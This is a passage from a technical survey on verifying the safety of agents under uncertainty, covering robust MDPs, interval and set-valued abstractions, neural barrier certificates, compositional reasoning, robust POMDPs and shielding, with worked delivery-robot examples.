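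Pérez points out that robust policy iteration is not strongly polynomial because it relies on linear programming, so its number of arithmetic steps depends on how many digits the input numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that OpenAI has found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Using it in place of the usual solver makes robust policy iteration strongly polynomial too, again for a fixed discount factor. Engineers probably won't notice much difference, since existing solvers already handle programs of this size quickly.

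### An exact method for all omega-regular requirements

Discounting suits rewards, but safety requirements need undiscounted probabilities, and some concern what happens forever. Omega-regular requirements are those that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs, including every LTL formula, such as "keep returning to the charger". *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, August 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact worst-case probability for any such requirement, provided the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular and defined by linear inequalities. Earlier work by some of the same researchers could only determine whether the agent can guarantee success with certainty, or with some probability above zero.

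An ordinary MDP can be solved as a single linear program. Suilen and colleagues note that this approach fails for robust MDPs because the agent and nature have opposing objectives, which makes the natural version of the program nonconvex. Asadi and colleagues therefore use a linear program only for nature's side and improve the agent's policy in an outer loop.

The program treats probability as a fluid that flows through the model. For the robot that always takes the short route, let N be the expected number of departures per errand, and let f_c, f_r and f_d be the expected numbers of collisions, returns and deliveries. These quantities must satisfy:

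- N = 1 + f_r, because the robot departs once at the beginning and once after each return
- f_c + f_r + f_d = N, because every departure ends in one of the three outcomes
- f_c ≤ 0.058 N, f_d ≥ 0.67 N, and so on for the other limits

The limits apply to proportions such as f_c/N, but a linear program can't contain one unknown divided by another, so we multiply both sides of each limit by N. Nature then makes f_c as large as possible, which gives N = 1.37, f_r = 0.37, f_d = 0.92 and f_c = 0.08. This is the same 8% as before, but from one exact calculation instead of a sequence of approximations.

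For requirements about what happens forever, the method first gives each state of the product a number, called a colour. A run is acceptable if the highest colour it visits infinitely often is even, as in a parity game. For "keep returning to the charger", the charger has colour 2 and every other state has colour 1, so a run is acceptable only if it visits the charger infinitely often.

The algorithm then looks for traps, which are regions where nature can keep the run forever while visiting every state again and again. If the highest colour in a trap is odd, nature can break the requirement by keeping the run there. If it is even, the algorithm removes the states with that colour and searches the rest of the region for smaller traps. Nature's best plan is to steer the run into a trap whose highest colour is odd. The worst-case chance of meeting the requirement is therefore the worst-case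 chance of never entering such a trap, which the linear program can compute.

Suppose the door to the charger opens on each attempt with a probability between 0 and 10%. Nature can choose 0, which leaves the robot outside forever. The algorithm can handle such a range, unlike most methods for robust MDPs, because its definition of a trap allows nature to set the probability of any transition to zero if its range includes zero.

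The outer loop improves the agent's policy in two ways. The first is the ordinary switch to an action with a better one-step worst case. This can miss actions that help only when repeated. For example, suppose a robot can either leave its room, which leads to success with a probability of 90%, or step to the charger and come back. If its current policy is to leave, the room and the charger both have a value of 90%, so stepping to the charger looks no better than leaving. But a robot that goes back and forth forever visits the charger infinitely often, so it succeeds with certainty.

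When no one-step switch helps, the algorithm groups states with the same value. Within each group, it checks whether the agent can use only actions that don't lower the value and still satisfy the requirement with certainty for as long as nature keeps the run there. If nature lets the run leave, the run moves to states that are better for the agent on average, so the agent gains in both cases.

Asadi and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with the exact values and the best policies for both sides, and that neither side needs memory or randomness in the product. The number of rounds is at most the number of possible policies, which already exceeds a million for two actions and 20 states. Their experiments took far fewer rounds, as is usual with policy iteration. They also show that the threshold problem is in both NP and coNP, so a computer can check short proofs of either a yes or a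 no answer. Problems in both classes often turn out to have polynomial-time algorithms, but whether this one does was still open when they wrote.

### Where the new method is faster

The older approach lists the corners of every uncertainty set, builds the equivalent stochastic game, and solves it. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own algorithm on three families of models, running both on a laptop processor with a limit of 120 seconds per run. The two methods returned the same values whenever both finished.

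The number of possible next states grows with the size of the model in both the randomly generated Garnet models and a warehouse model where the agent orders stock against uncertain demand. This makes the number of corners grow rapidly. The older method ran out of time at a few hundred states, while the new one solved warehouse models with about 1,200. At the largest sizes the older method could handle, the new one was roughly ten to a hundred times faster.

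On FrozenLake, the grid where an agent must avoid holes, the older method was instead about ten times faster and handled grids of more than 10,000 states. Each move there has at most three possible outcomes, so every uncertainty set has few corners and the game is hardly larger than the original model. The new method spent most of its time solving linear programs.

The delivery robot is like FrozenLake here, with three possible outcomes for a short trip and two for a long one. An engineer should therefore count the possible next states before choosing a method. Even the larger figure is small for a real system, but these were research programs written in Python, and a faster implementation would presumably raise both limits.

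### Software

Engineers rarely need to write these algorithms themselves. Suilen and colleagues name PRISM and Storm as model checkers that include dynamic programming for robust MDPs, including value iteration of the kind described above. Support is best for (s, a)-rectangular sets. When nature's choices are independent between states but not between actions in the same state, the Bellman equation is harder to solve, and researchers have mostly developed separate methods for particular shapes of uncertainty set.

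Storm can also analyse parametric MDPs, in which several transitions share unknown numbers, as can a tool called PROPhESY. The usual analysis for parametric models is parameter synthesis, which checks whether there are parameter values for which every policy meets the requirement. Users should make sure the software isn't doing this when they need a robust analysis, which checks whether a single policy meets the requirement for every parameter value. For the robot, parameter synthesis would show whether the roads could be safe enough for any route to meet the requirement, which wouldn't help an operator who doesn't know how safe the roads are.

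### When the check fails

A failed check can mean that the task is too dangerous or that too little is known about it. Computing the best case alongside the worst case helps distinguish the two. For "always short", the best case from 200 trips is about 0.5% and the worst case is 8.0%. The 5% limit lies between them, so the policy may well be safe enough, and more data could show it.

Now suppose the limit were 0.3%. The short route's risk is above that even in the best case, so more short trips would almost certainly confirm that it is unacceptable. The long route also fails, because its risk may be as high as 1%, but its risk could also be close to zero. The operator should therefore collect data on the long route. About 1,000 trips without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that its risk is below 0.3%.

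If every policy fails even in the best case, no analysis will help, and the task has to change. The operator could slow the robot down, add a third route, or let it call for a human driver at the worst crossing. These changes alter the MDP, so the engineer needs new estimates. The operator could also relax the limit, or check whether the formula is stricter than intended.

If the bound is merely too cautious, the statistics are the first thing to examine. For the same 200 trips, Hoeffding's inequality would give a worst case of about 17%, compared with 8% from the Clopper–Pearson method. Sharing parameters across several transitions can narrow the intervals further, if the engineer can justify the formulas.

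Some of the remaining caution comes from combining separate intervals. If a robot always takes the short route, its chance of a collision depends only on how often trips that don't end in a return end in a collision. This happened in 4 of 154 cases (2.6%), and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of about 6.5% at 95% confidence. The general method, which works for any policy, gives 8%, so it adds about 1.5 percentage points. The rest of the gap between 2.6% and 8% comes from a shortage of data. This direct calculation works only because the policy is so simple, and the short route still fails the 5% limit.

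Treating very unlikely models the same as likelier ones can also lead to caution. An operator with a prior based on weather records could instead require the guarantee to hold on only 99% of days and keep the robot indoors on the rest.

An operator who can't wait for more data can still use the short route on some errands. If the robot chooses once at the start of each errand, taking "always short" with a probability of 57% and "always long" otherwise, its worst case is 0.57 × 8.0% + 0.43 × 1%, or about 5%. This meets the specification as written, but the risk may still be 8% on errands that use the short route. Residents of that street might reasonably object that the limit was meant to apply after the route is chosen. If so, the operator has to write a separate requirement for each route.

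## Handling systems too large or too continuous to enumerate

The delivery robot's model has three states only because it leaves out almost everything about how the robot drives. A model of its movements might need ten variables: the robot's position along and across the street, its speed, its heading, its battery charge, the time of day, and the position (two numbers), speed and heading of the nearest pedestrian. With ten possible values for each variable, the model has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, states. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 80 gigabytes, not counting transition probabilities. A second pedestrian adds four variables and multiplies the number of states by 10,000.

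Some systems have too many states to enumerate, a problem researchers call state explosion. It is worse for physical systems because speeds and positions are continuous, so even ten billion states are only a rough approximation. An engineer can divide the continuous space into regions, train a neural network to serve as a proof, check the parts of a system separately, or have the agent learn a compact description of what it sees. Learning a compact description usually means giving up the proof of safety. The other methods keep it, but each requires assumptions about the system.

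### Dividing the space into regions

The most direct approach is to treat each region of the space as one state of an interval MDP. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, do this for systems that change according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + q + w

Here x is the current state, x′ is the next one, u is the control input, and q is a known disturbance. The matrices A and B describe the system's dynamics and are also known. The noise w is random, and nobody needs to know its distribution. The method has five steps:

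1. Divide the relevant part of the space into regions. Everything outside becomes a single state that counts as failure.
2. Give each action a target point. Allow the action in a region only if, from every point in that region, some permitted control input would take the system exactly to the target if there were no noise.
3. Collect samples of the noise, add each one to the target point, and count how many land in each region. Turn the counts into probability intervals.
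4. Solve the interval MDP for the policy with the best worst case. If the guaranteed probability of success is too low, collect more samples and try again.
5. During operation, look up the region the system is in and the policy's action there, then compute the control input that steers towards the target.

Suppose a robot moves along a pavement divided into one-metre stretches, and can move up to two metres per step. If it aims for the middle of the next stretch, the target is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, which is always within the robot's range. The robot lands in the right stretch if noise shifts it less than half a metre off target. If 800 of 1,000 recorded disturbances are that small, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 82% for the probability of this transition.

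The second step matters because an action leads to the same target from anywhere in the region, so ignoring the system's exact position within the region introduces no error. In most other methods, this error grows with the number of time steps, which limits them to requirements with a deadline. The guarantee here can also cover requirements without a deadline.

In the largest test, a satellite must dock with another while avoiding a third. Its six-dimensional state space was divided into 158,125 regions. With 3,200 noise samples, the interval MDP had about 339 million transitions, and the calculation took a little over an hour. The guaranteed probability of success was 56%, while the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulated runs. Both figures are low because the noise was deliberately strong, but the gap of 18 percentage points shows how cautious the bound can be.

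With 20,000 samples, the model grew to 560 million transitions and no longer fit in 64 gigabytes of memory. Badings and colleagues solved this by merging states with similar probabilities of success at each time step and giving each merged group the lowest probability among its members. The guarantee remains valid but becomes slightly more cautious, and the method works only for requirements with a deadline.

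The number of regions is a much bigger obstacle than the number of samples. Many transitions share an interval because the noise is the same everywhere, which leaves about 6.4 million distinct intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each may be wrong with a probability of at most 8 in a billion. With Hoeffding's inequality and 3,200 samples, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for a single interval at 95% confidence and only 5.5 points when all the intervals must hold together.

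The researchers also tested a drone that has to reach a target in turbulence. AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022) describes a choice much like the delivery robot's. The drone takes a short, narrow path in weak turbulence and a longer path around the obstacles in strong turbulence. When the researchers replaced the intervals with point estimates, the drone's success rate in simulation was far below the calculated probability. With intervals, its success rate stayed above the guarantee, which reached the required 75% once there were 3,200 samples.

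With the intervals, the engineer also doesn't have to specify the noise distribution. On a building temperature problem, StocHy, an older tool that needs the exact distribution, gave similar guarantees but took 45 minutes, compared with 3–9 seconds for the new method. The new method was slightly more cautious near the edges of the temperature range, as expected, since it has to estimate the probabilities.

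### When the dynamics are uncertain too

The satellite method requires exact values for A and B, but an engineer may know only that a drone's mass lies within a range, such as 0.75 to 1.25 kilograms. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) treats the wind as random and the mass as model uncertainty.

For each noise sample, the method computes a box containing every position the drone could reach, given the range of possible masses. The lower limit on a transition's probability counts only the boxes that lie entirely inside the region, and the upper limit counts every box that touches it. If 700 of 1,000 boxes lie inside a region and 850 touch it, the probability is between about 70% and 85%, before allowing for sampling error. More wind data would reduce the sampling error, but narrowing the 15-point gap would require measuring the drone's mass more precisely.

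Badings and colleagues compared this method with one that assumed a mass of one kilogram. They set the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. When the true mass was at either end of the range, the controllers that assumed one kilogram fell short of their guarantee from 6% of starting states. The new controllers met theirs from every starting state, even for masses well outside the range. In a building example, accounting for uncertainty increased the largest model from 52 to 82 million transitions and the run time from five to eight minutes.

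Both methods assume that the system is linear and that the noise distribution doesn't change. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so dividing each dimension more coarsely only delays the problem. The satellite model already divided four of its six dimensions into just five intervals each.

### When smaller regions don't help

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that using smaller regions can fail to improve a disappointing bound, even when the engineer knows the dynamics and the noise distribution exactly. They studied a common construction for nonlinear systems that also divides the possible disturbances into pieces. For each region and each piece, it computes the set of places the system could reach. The lower limit on a transition's probability counts only sets that fit entirely inside the destination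 region. If the dynamics stretch distances, these sets can stay larger than the regions however small the regions become.

Suppose there are ten equally likely pieces. The first leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on, up to the tenth, which leads to region 10 or 11. No piece is certain to lead to any one region, so every region's lower limit is zero. Regions 2 to 10 each have an upper limit of 20%, because two pieces can lead there. Nature can then assign 20% to each of regions 2 to 6, which leaves nothing for regions 7 to 11. If regions 7 to 11 are the goal, the worst-case chance of reaching it is zero. But pieces 7 to 10 always lead to the goal, so the real chance is at least 40%.

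With 100 pieces and correspondingly smaller regions, the real chance of reaching the same half of the space is at least 49%, but the intervals still give zero because separate intervals don't record which regions belong to the same piece.

A set-valued MDP does record this. It might give a 10% chance of landing "in region 7 or 8", so nature can only choose between those two. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, as the regions shrink, the bounds from set-valued MDPs converge to the exact probability for every temporal logic formula over finite runs, given a fixed time horizon. In a one-dimensional temperature problem, the gap between the upper and lower bounds fell below two percentage points after eight rounds of refinement, while the interval version didn't improve at all. The same pattern appeared in a two-dimensional problem, where a robot cart had to dry off on a carpet if it drove through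 water on the way to its charger.

This result applies to only one way of building interval MDPs. The satellite method avoids the problem because, for each noise sample, an action leads to a single point instead of a set. The case of the drone with the unknown mass is less clear, since its boxes can overlap several small regions. It is probably best to try a few region sizes and check whether the bounds improve.

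### Training a network as a certificate

A grid stores a separate value for every region. A certificate replaces them with one function whose properties prove that the system is safe. For a system with chance, such a function V must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most p in every starting state.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

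Mathematicians call a process that meets the last condition a supermartingale. The four conditions imply that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state, so if more than a fraction p of runs reached one, the average of V would exceed p, which the conditions rule out.

The delivery robot has a simple certificate for "always short": V is 0 after a delivery, 1 after a collision, and 0.08 at the start. With the worst probabilities from the 200 recorded trips, the expected value after one trip is 0.058 × 1 + 0.272 × 0.08, or just under 0.08, so the last condition holds. Anyone can check the 8% bound this way without running value iteration.

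In a continuous space, the function must have the right shape everywhere and is hard to find by hand. A neural network can take many shapes, so researchers train one to meet the conditions at sampled points. This doesn't prove that the conditions hold at the points in between, so a separate program has to check them all. If it finds a violation, the researchers add that point to the training data and retrain the network. Some call the checked result a neural proof, as in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025).

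A network that passes the check gives the same kind of guarantee as a formula written by a mathematician. How it was trained doesn't matter, because the proof depends only on the finished function. But training may never produce a valid certificate, even if the system is safe.

Checking is usually the bottleneck. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trained very small networks to prove temporal logic properties of hardware designs, then verified the networks with an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Verification took most of the computing time, but the method still scaled better than traditional symbolic model checking.

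*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training the network on whole sets of states instead of individual points. The program computes an outer bound on the network's outputs over each set, so the certificate is valid by construction once the training error reaches zero. The computation grows polynomially, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most of the benchmarks, particularly the high-dimensional ones.

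### Thousands of variables

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies by far the largest systems here, a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Competing methods either found no certificate or ran out of memory.

Their guarantee covers the worst case over all permitted disturbances and doesn't involve probabilities. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one. If B is at or below a fixed level between the two, it must stay there after the next step, whatever the disturbance, so the system can never become unsafe.

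The method scales because it handles only monotone systems, where a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. In a simple traffic model, for example, more cars on the road now never mean fewer cars later. Alavi and colleagues proved that if such a system is safe, and increasing any variable never makes an unsafe state safe, then the system has a monotone barrier certificate.

To check a box-shaped region, it is then enough to test its top corner, where every variable has its largest value. If the next state from that corner is acceptable, so is the next state from every other point in the box. In a thousand-dimensional box, this means testing one corner instead of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Under mild assumptions about how the space is divided, the number of simulator runs grows only linearly with the number of variables.

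The engineer doesn't need to know the system's equations, but does need a simulator that gives exact answers and a good reason to believe that the system is monotone. Many systems are not monotone. For example, a delivery robot that drives faster may reach a crossing just before a cyclist instead of just after, so more speed can make the outcome better or worse. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. This extends the method to more systems, though treating helpful and harmful influences separately can make the bounds more conservative.

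### One certificate for many models

Certificates can also cover model uncertainty. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) studies continuous systems whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. It treats each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. A single function of the state and the parameters can then prove a bound for every parameter value in a region.

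The main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with at least 90% probability. At each step, the agent can add up to 0.6, while one unknown parameter adds a constant drift and another scales the noise. If the drift is −1 and there is no noise, the walk always goes down, so no policy can succeed. If the drift is 0.5, the walk always goes up. The method therefore divides the parameter values into those where the requirement holds and those where it fails, leaving a small share undecided.

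This is the first method for parametric MDPs with general continuous states and actions, but its guarantee can be weaker than the robust guarantees in the previous sections. Those require one policy that works without knowledge of the parameters, whereas Mallik and Žikelić allow the policy to depend on them when the agent chooses its actions. A drone could use such a policy only if it could measure its mass first. The method also uses polynomials instead of neural networks, and it was tested only on random walks.

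### Checking the parts separately

Many large systems consist of parts that affect each other through only a few quantities. If each of the ten variables at the start of this section were a separate part, an engineer would have 100 values to check instead of ten billion combinations. But each part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, so the engineer has to make assumptions about them.

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings and colleagues used this approach for a building with five rooms, each with its own radiator. The ten variables are the temperatures of the rooms and radiators, and every room has to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C for five hours. Even a model of two rooms ran out of memory, so they analysed each room alone and treated the heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance. While all the rooms are within the permitted range, neighbouring rooms differ by at most 5 °C,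 which limits this disturbance. This replaced one ten-dimensional problem with five two-dimensional ones, so the computation grew only in proportion to the number of rooms.

The argument assumes that each room's neighbours are safe, but it isn't circular. If the building ever leaves the permitted range, some room must leave it first, and until then the assumption about its neighbours was true. If each of the five rooms has at most a 1% chance of leaving the range while its neighbours stay within it, the chance that any of them does so is at most 5%.

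Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general version. For each part, the engineer proves that a safe state stays safe if the inputs meet the assumption, and that the outputs meet the guarantee whenever the state is safe. The engineer then checks that the guarantees of all the parts, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply each part's assumption. If they do, the whole system is safe.

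The rule also extends to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Like stored energy, a Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and it falls over time unless something disturbs the system. Two parts that each settle down alone may disturb each other enough to keep the combined system from settling, so the rule has to account for how strongly the parts affect each other.

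Suppose the energies of two parts are E₁ and E₂, and the first part affects the second. With an outside disturbance a, their rates of change might satisfy

- E₁′ ≤ a − E₁
- E₂′ ≤ 0.5 E₁ − E₂

Adding these gives (E₁ + E₂)′ ≤ a − 0.5 E₁ − E₂. Without an outside disturbance, the total energy falls, so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. The first part loses energy fast enough to make up for its effect on the second. Capucci and Myers call this spare capacity slack. If the first part affected the second with a strength of 2 instead of 0.5, the unweighted sum would no longer prove stability, but giving E₁ three times as much weight as E₂ would. If each part affected the other with a strength of 2, no weighting would help, because such a system can be unstable.

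The paper is purely theoretical. Its framework includes systems with randomness and partial observations, but it leaves supermartingale certificates for richer temporal requirements to future work. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for safety. Under a condition on the connections, the sum of the parts' barrier functions is a barrier certificate for the whole system.

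Engineers don't have to start again when something changes. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) points out that adding a device to a power grid requires only a certificate for that device and a new check of the connections. The main disadvantage is that the analysis is conservative, because each part has to cope with everything its assumption allows, including disturbances that its real neighbours never cause. If the parts interact strongly, the bound may be too weak to use. These methods also usually require precise knowledge of the network's dynamics, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes is often unavailable.

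### Learning from pixels

None of these methods works directly on camera images. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and no simple equation describes how they change when a robot turns a corner. The usual solution is to train a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to plan with the latent state instead of the image.

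*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) builds on SLAC, a method introduced in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019). SLAC first learns a compact representation and then learns the task within it. Hogewind and colleagues train the latent model to predict safety violations as well as rewards. They also train a safety critic, a network that estimates future violations, which they use to steer the policy away from actions that would exceed the limit. On standard benchmarks, their method was competitive with earlier ones in reward, safety and computing requirements.

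*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) also uses the latent model to generate artificial experience. The agent can practise on this experience, so it needs fewer potentially dangerous trials in the real environment.

A latent model has no proved relation to the real system. In an interval abstraction, the true transition probabilities lie within the intervals with a stated confidence, so a bound for the abstraction also holds for the system with that confidence. If a latent model's network compresses an image of a child on the road to the same numbers as an image of an empty road, the safety critic can't tell them apart, and the method doesn't limit how often this happens. The resulting policy may do well in tests, but its risk has no proved bound.

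Enough collision-free test runs can put an upper bound on the finished policy's risk, but only under the test conditions. They don't cover the risks the agent took while learning.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest example | Kind of requirement | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval abstraction | 6 dimensions | Reach a goal and avoid danger | Lower bound on the probability, with stated confidence |
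| Set-valued abstraction | 2 dimensions | Temporal logic with a deadline | Upper and lower bounds that converge to the exact probability, if the model is known |
| Neural barrier certificate for monotone systems | 13,659 dimensions | Never enter an unsafe state | Holds for every permitted disturbance, but involves no probabilities |
| Interval abstraction of separate parts | 10 dimensions, as five parts with two each | Stay within a range until a deadline | Lower bound for each part, with stated confidence, if the assumptions about its neighbours hold |
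| Latent model learned from pixels | Camera images | Keep an average cost below a limit | Test results only |

A method can reach thousands of dimensions only when the system has a helpful structure, so the dimensions are not directly comparable. For a general system with random disturbances, six dimensions is closer to what a direct abstraction can handle. The ten-variable street model is beyond that, so its engineer would have to split it up. One part could be the robot's braking, with an interval abstraction over its speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. Another could be the camera, which the engineer would assume detects a person within a certain distance at least 99.9% of the time. Nobody can derive that figure from the camera's network, so it has to come from tests on the streets where the robot will drive.

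## Handling an agent that cannot see the whole situation

In the models so far, the agent knew which state it was in, and only the transition probabilities were uncertain. A robot at a crossing may know neither how often people step out nor whether someone is on the crossing now. Even a camera that detects 99.9% of people sometimes misses one, and no camera can see a person behind a parked van.

### Beliefs

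In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state. It receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent has to use what it has seen and done before. It can summarise this history in a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

Suppose a crossing has two states, "occupied" and "empty", and the robot starts with a 10% belief that it is occupied. Its camera detects a person 90% of the time when someone is there and 5% of the time when nobody is. If the camera detects no one, the belief falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 1.2%.

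The robot then waits a moment and looks again. Updating the belief takes two steps:

1. Predict how the state may have changed. If a person on the crossing leaves with a probability of 50%, and someone arrives at an empty crossing with a probability of 5%, the belief rises to about 5.5%.
2. Correct the prediction with the new observation. If the camera again reports nothing, the belief falls to about 0.6%.

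In general, the new belief in a state s′ after action a and observation z is proportional to

O(z | s′) · Σ b(s) P(s, a, s′)

where b is the old belief, the sum runs over all states s, and O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′.

### Why engineers settle for finite memory

A POMDP can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best policy may need infinite memory and that computing it is undecidable in general.

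The usual compromise is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest observation determine the action and the next node. For example, "cross after two clear readings in a row" needs two nodes to record whether the previous reading was clear.

Once the engineer fixes the controller, its performance is easy to compute. Pairing each model state with each memory node gives a product model, which has four states in the crossing example, and the methods for fully visible models apply to it. Finding a good controller is still hard. No algorithm can determine the best number of nodes in every case, so Galesloot and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose it.

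### When the probabilities are uncertain too

A robust POMDP combines hidden states with an uncertainty set. Suppose the probability that someone arrives at the empty crossing is known only to be between 2% and 20%. After the same two clear readings, the robot's belief that the crossing is occupied could be from 0.3% to 2.6%. If the operator allows the robot to cross only when that belief is below 1%, these readings are not enough to determine whether it may cross.

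When the agent can see the full state, it often makes no difference whether nature must choose the probabilities once or can choose again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can matter when the agent can't see the state. In the paper's example, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature chooses once, but only 65½ if nature can choose repeatedly.

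A simpler example shows why. A robot meets a person on a narrow pavement and has to guess whether they will step left or right. Locals always step left. Visitors step left with an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. In half of all encounters, the robot sees from a distance that the person is a visitor. In the other half, glare prevents the robot from seeing who it is, and the person is equally likely to be a local or a visitor. The model uses the same state for a visitor about to step aside, whether or not the robot recognised them as a visitor earlier.

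If nature can choose p based on whether there is glare, it picks p = 0.5 when the robot has recognised a visitor and p = 0 when it hasn't. Under glare, locals then step left and visitors step right, so the robot is right only half the time in either situation.

If p has to be fixed beforehand, no single value is worst for the robot in both situations. The worst value on average is p = 0.5. The robot is then right 50% of the time without glare and, by guessing left, 75% of the time with it, for an average of 62.5%. It can guarantee this average without knowing p by always guessing left under glare and guessing left a quarter of the time otherwise. If it could always tell locals from visitors, it would be right 62.5% of the time under both rules.

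The difference arises because the worst p depends on what the robot believes, and nature can adapt to that belief if it chooses late. Bovy and colleagues also allow cases between choosing once and choosing at every step, such as when a town tries different places for its drone detectors before fixing them permanently.

An engineer who is unsure whether the probabilities are fixed can assume that they may change at every step. The resulting guarantee also holds if they are fixed, because that is one of the cases it covers. But the bound can be too cautious, and published methods don't always state which assumption they use. Bovy and colleagues found one earlier paper that defined its problem with a fixed unknown model but used an algorithm that let the model change at every step.

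### Which questions an algorithm can answer

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) settles much of what algorithms can decide about these models. It assumes that nature chooses again at every step, independently for each state and action, from uncertainty sets given as lists of their corners. It proves that, for every omega-regular requirement, solving such a model is equivalent to solving a two-player game with hidden information.

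Turning the model into a game works as in the fully visible case, with an opponent who picks among the corners of each uncertainty set. Turning a game into a model is harder because the opponent in a game may observe something after the agent moves and before making its own move, whereas nature responds to the agent's action at once. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding a state where the agent has only one useful action and nature makes its choice.

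The reductions work in both directions, so algorithms and impossibility results for the games also apply to robust POMDPs. The table shows the consequences when the agent sees only its observations and nature sees everything.

| Requirement | Can the agent ensure it on every run? | Can it ensure it with probability 1? | Can it reach a given probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | Exponential time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
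| Reach a target | Exponential time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Keep returning to a target | Exponential time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Enter bad states only finitely often | Exponential time | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether the agent can achieve at least a 95% chance of never colliding. An engineer may still be able to answer the question for a particular model. If the engineer finds, by any method, a controller with a worst-case collision risk of 4%, the answer is yes. But the search may go on forever without finding one that meets the 95% requirement or proving that none exists.

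A deadline removes this difficulty in principle because it makes the game finite, but the game can still be enormous. With two actions, two observations and ten decisions, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, although good algorithms don't try them one by one.

### Shields that track every possible state

Avoiding bad states with certainty is a decidable problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, to guarantee that an agent avoids bad states while it learns. The shield replaces the belief with the set of states the agent could be in. After each action and observation, it follows every possible transition from each state in the set and keeps the resulting states that fit the observation.

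A set of states is winning if, from any state in it, some policy based on such sets avoids the bad states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every set it could lead to is winning. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, so the same shield works for any probabilities that keep the same transitions possible. A shield that only has to avoid bad states remains valid if the engineer includes transitions that don't exist, but the guarantee fails if the engineer omits a real one.

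Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six small grid worlds of up to a few thousand states, with tasks such as reaching a goal, catching a robot or collecting rocks. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes. They trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, and counted violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

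| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually switched off after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The shield also often made learning faster. In one maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. However, the shield doesn't steer the agent towards its goal. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent moving at random with the shield reached the exit only 8% of the time.

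The shield's main limitation is that it ignores probabilities. The delivery robot's camera can miss a person any number of times in a row, so "occupied" remains possible however many clear readings the robot gets. If the robot must never enter an occupied crossing, the shield will never let it cross. This type of shield therefore suits systems where some observations rule out danger completely. In the escape task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two directions, and the agent scanned to narrow down where the other robot could be.

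### Paying to look

Scanning took the agent a turn, and other observations use up money, bandwidth or battery charge. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent chooses at each step what to do and whether to take a measurement. It aims to maximise the total reward minus the cost of measuring.

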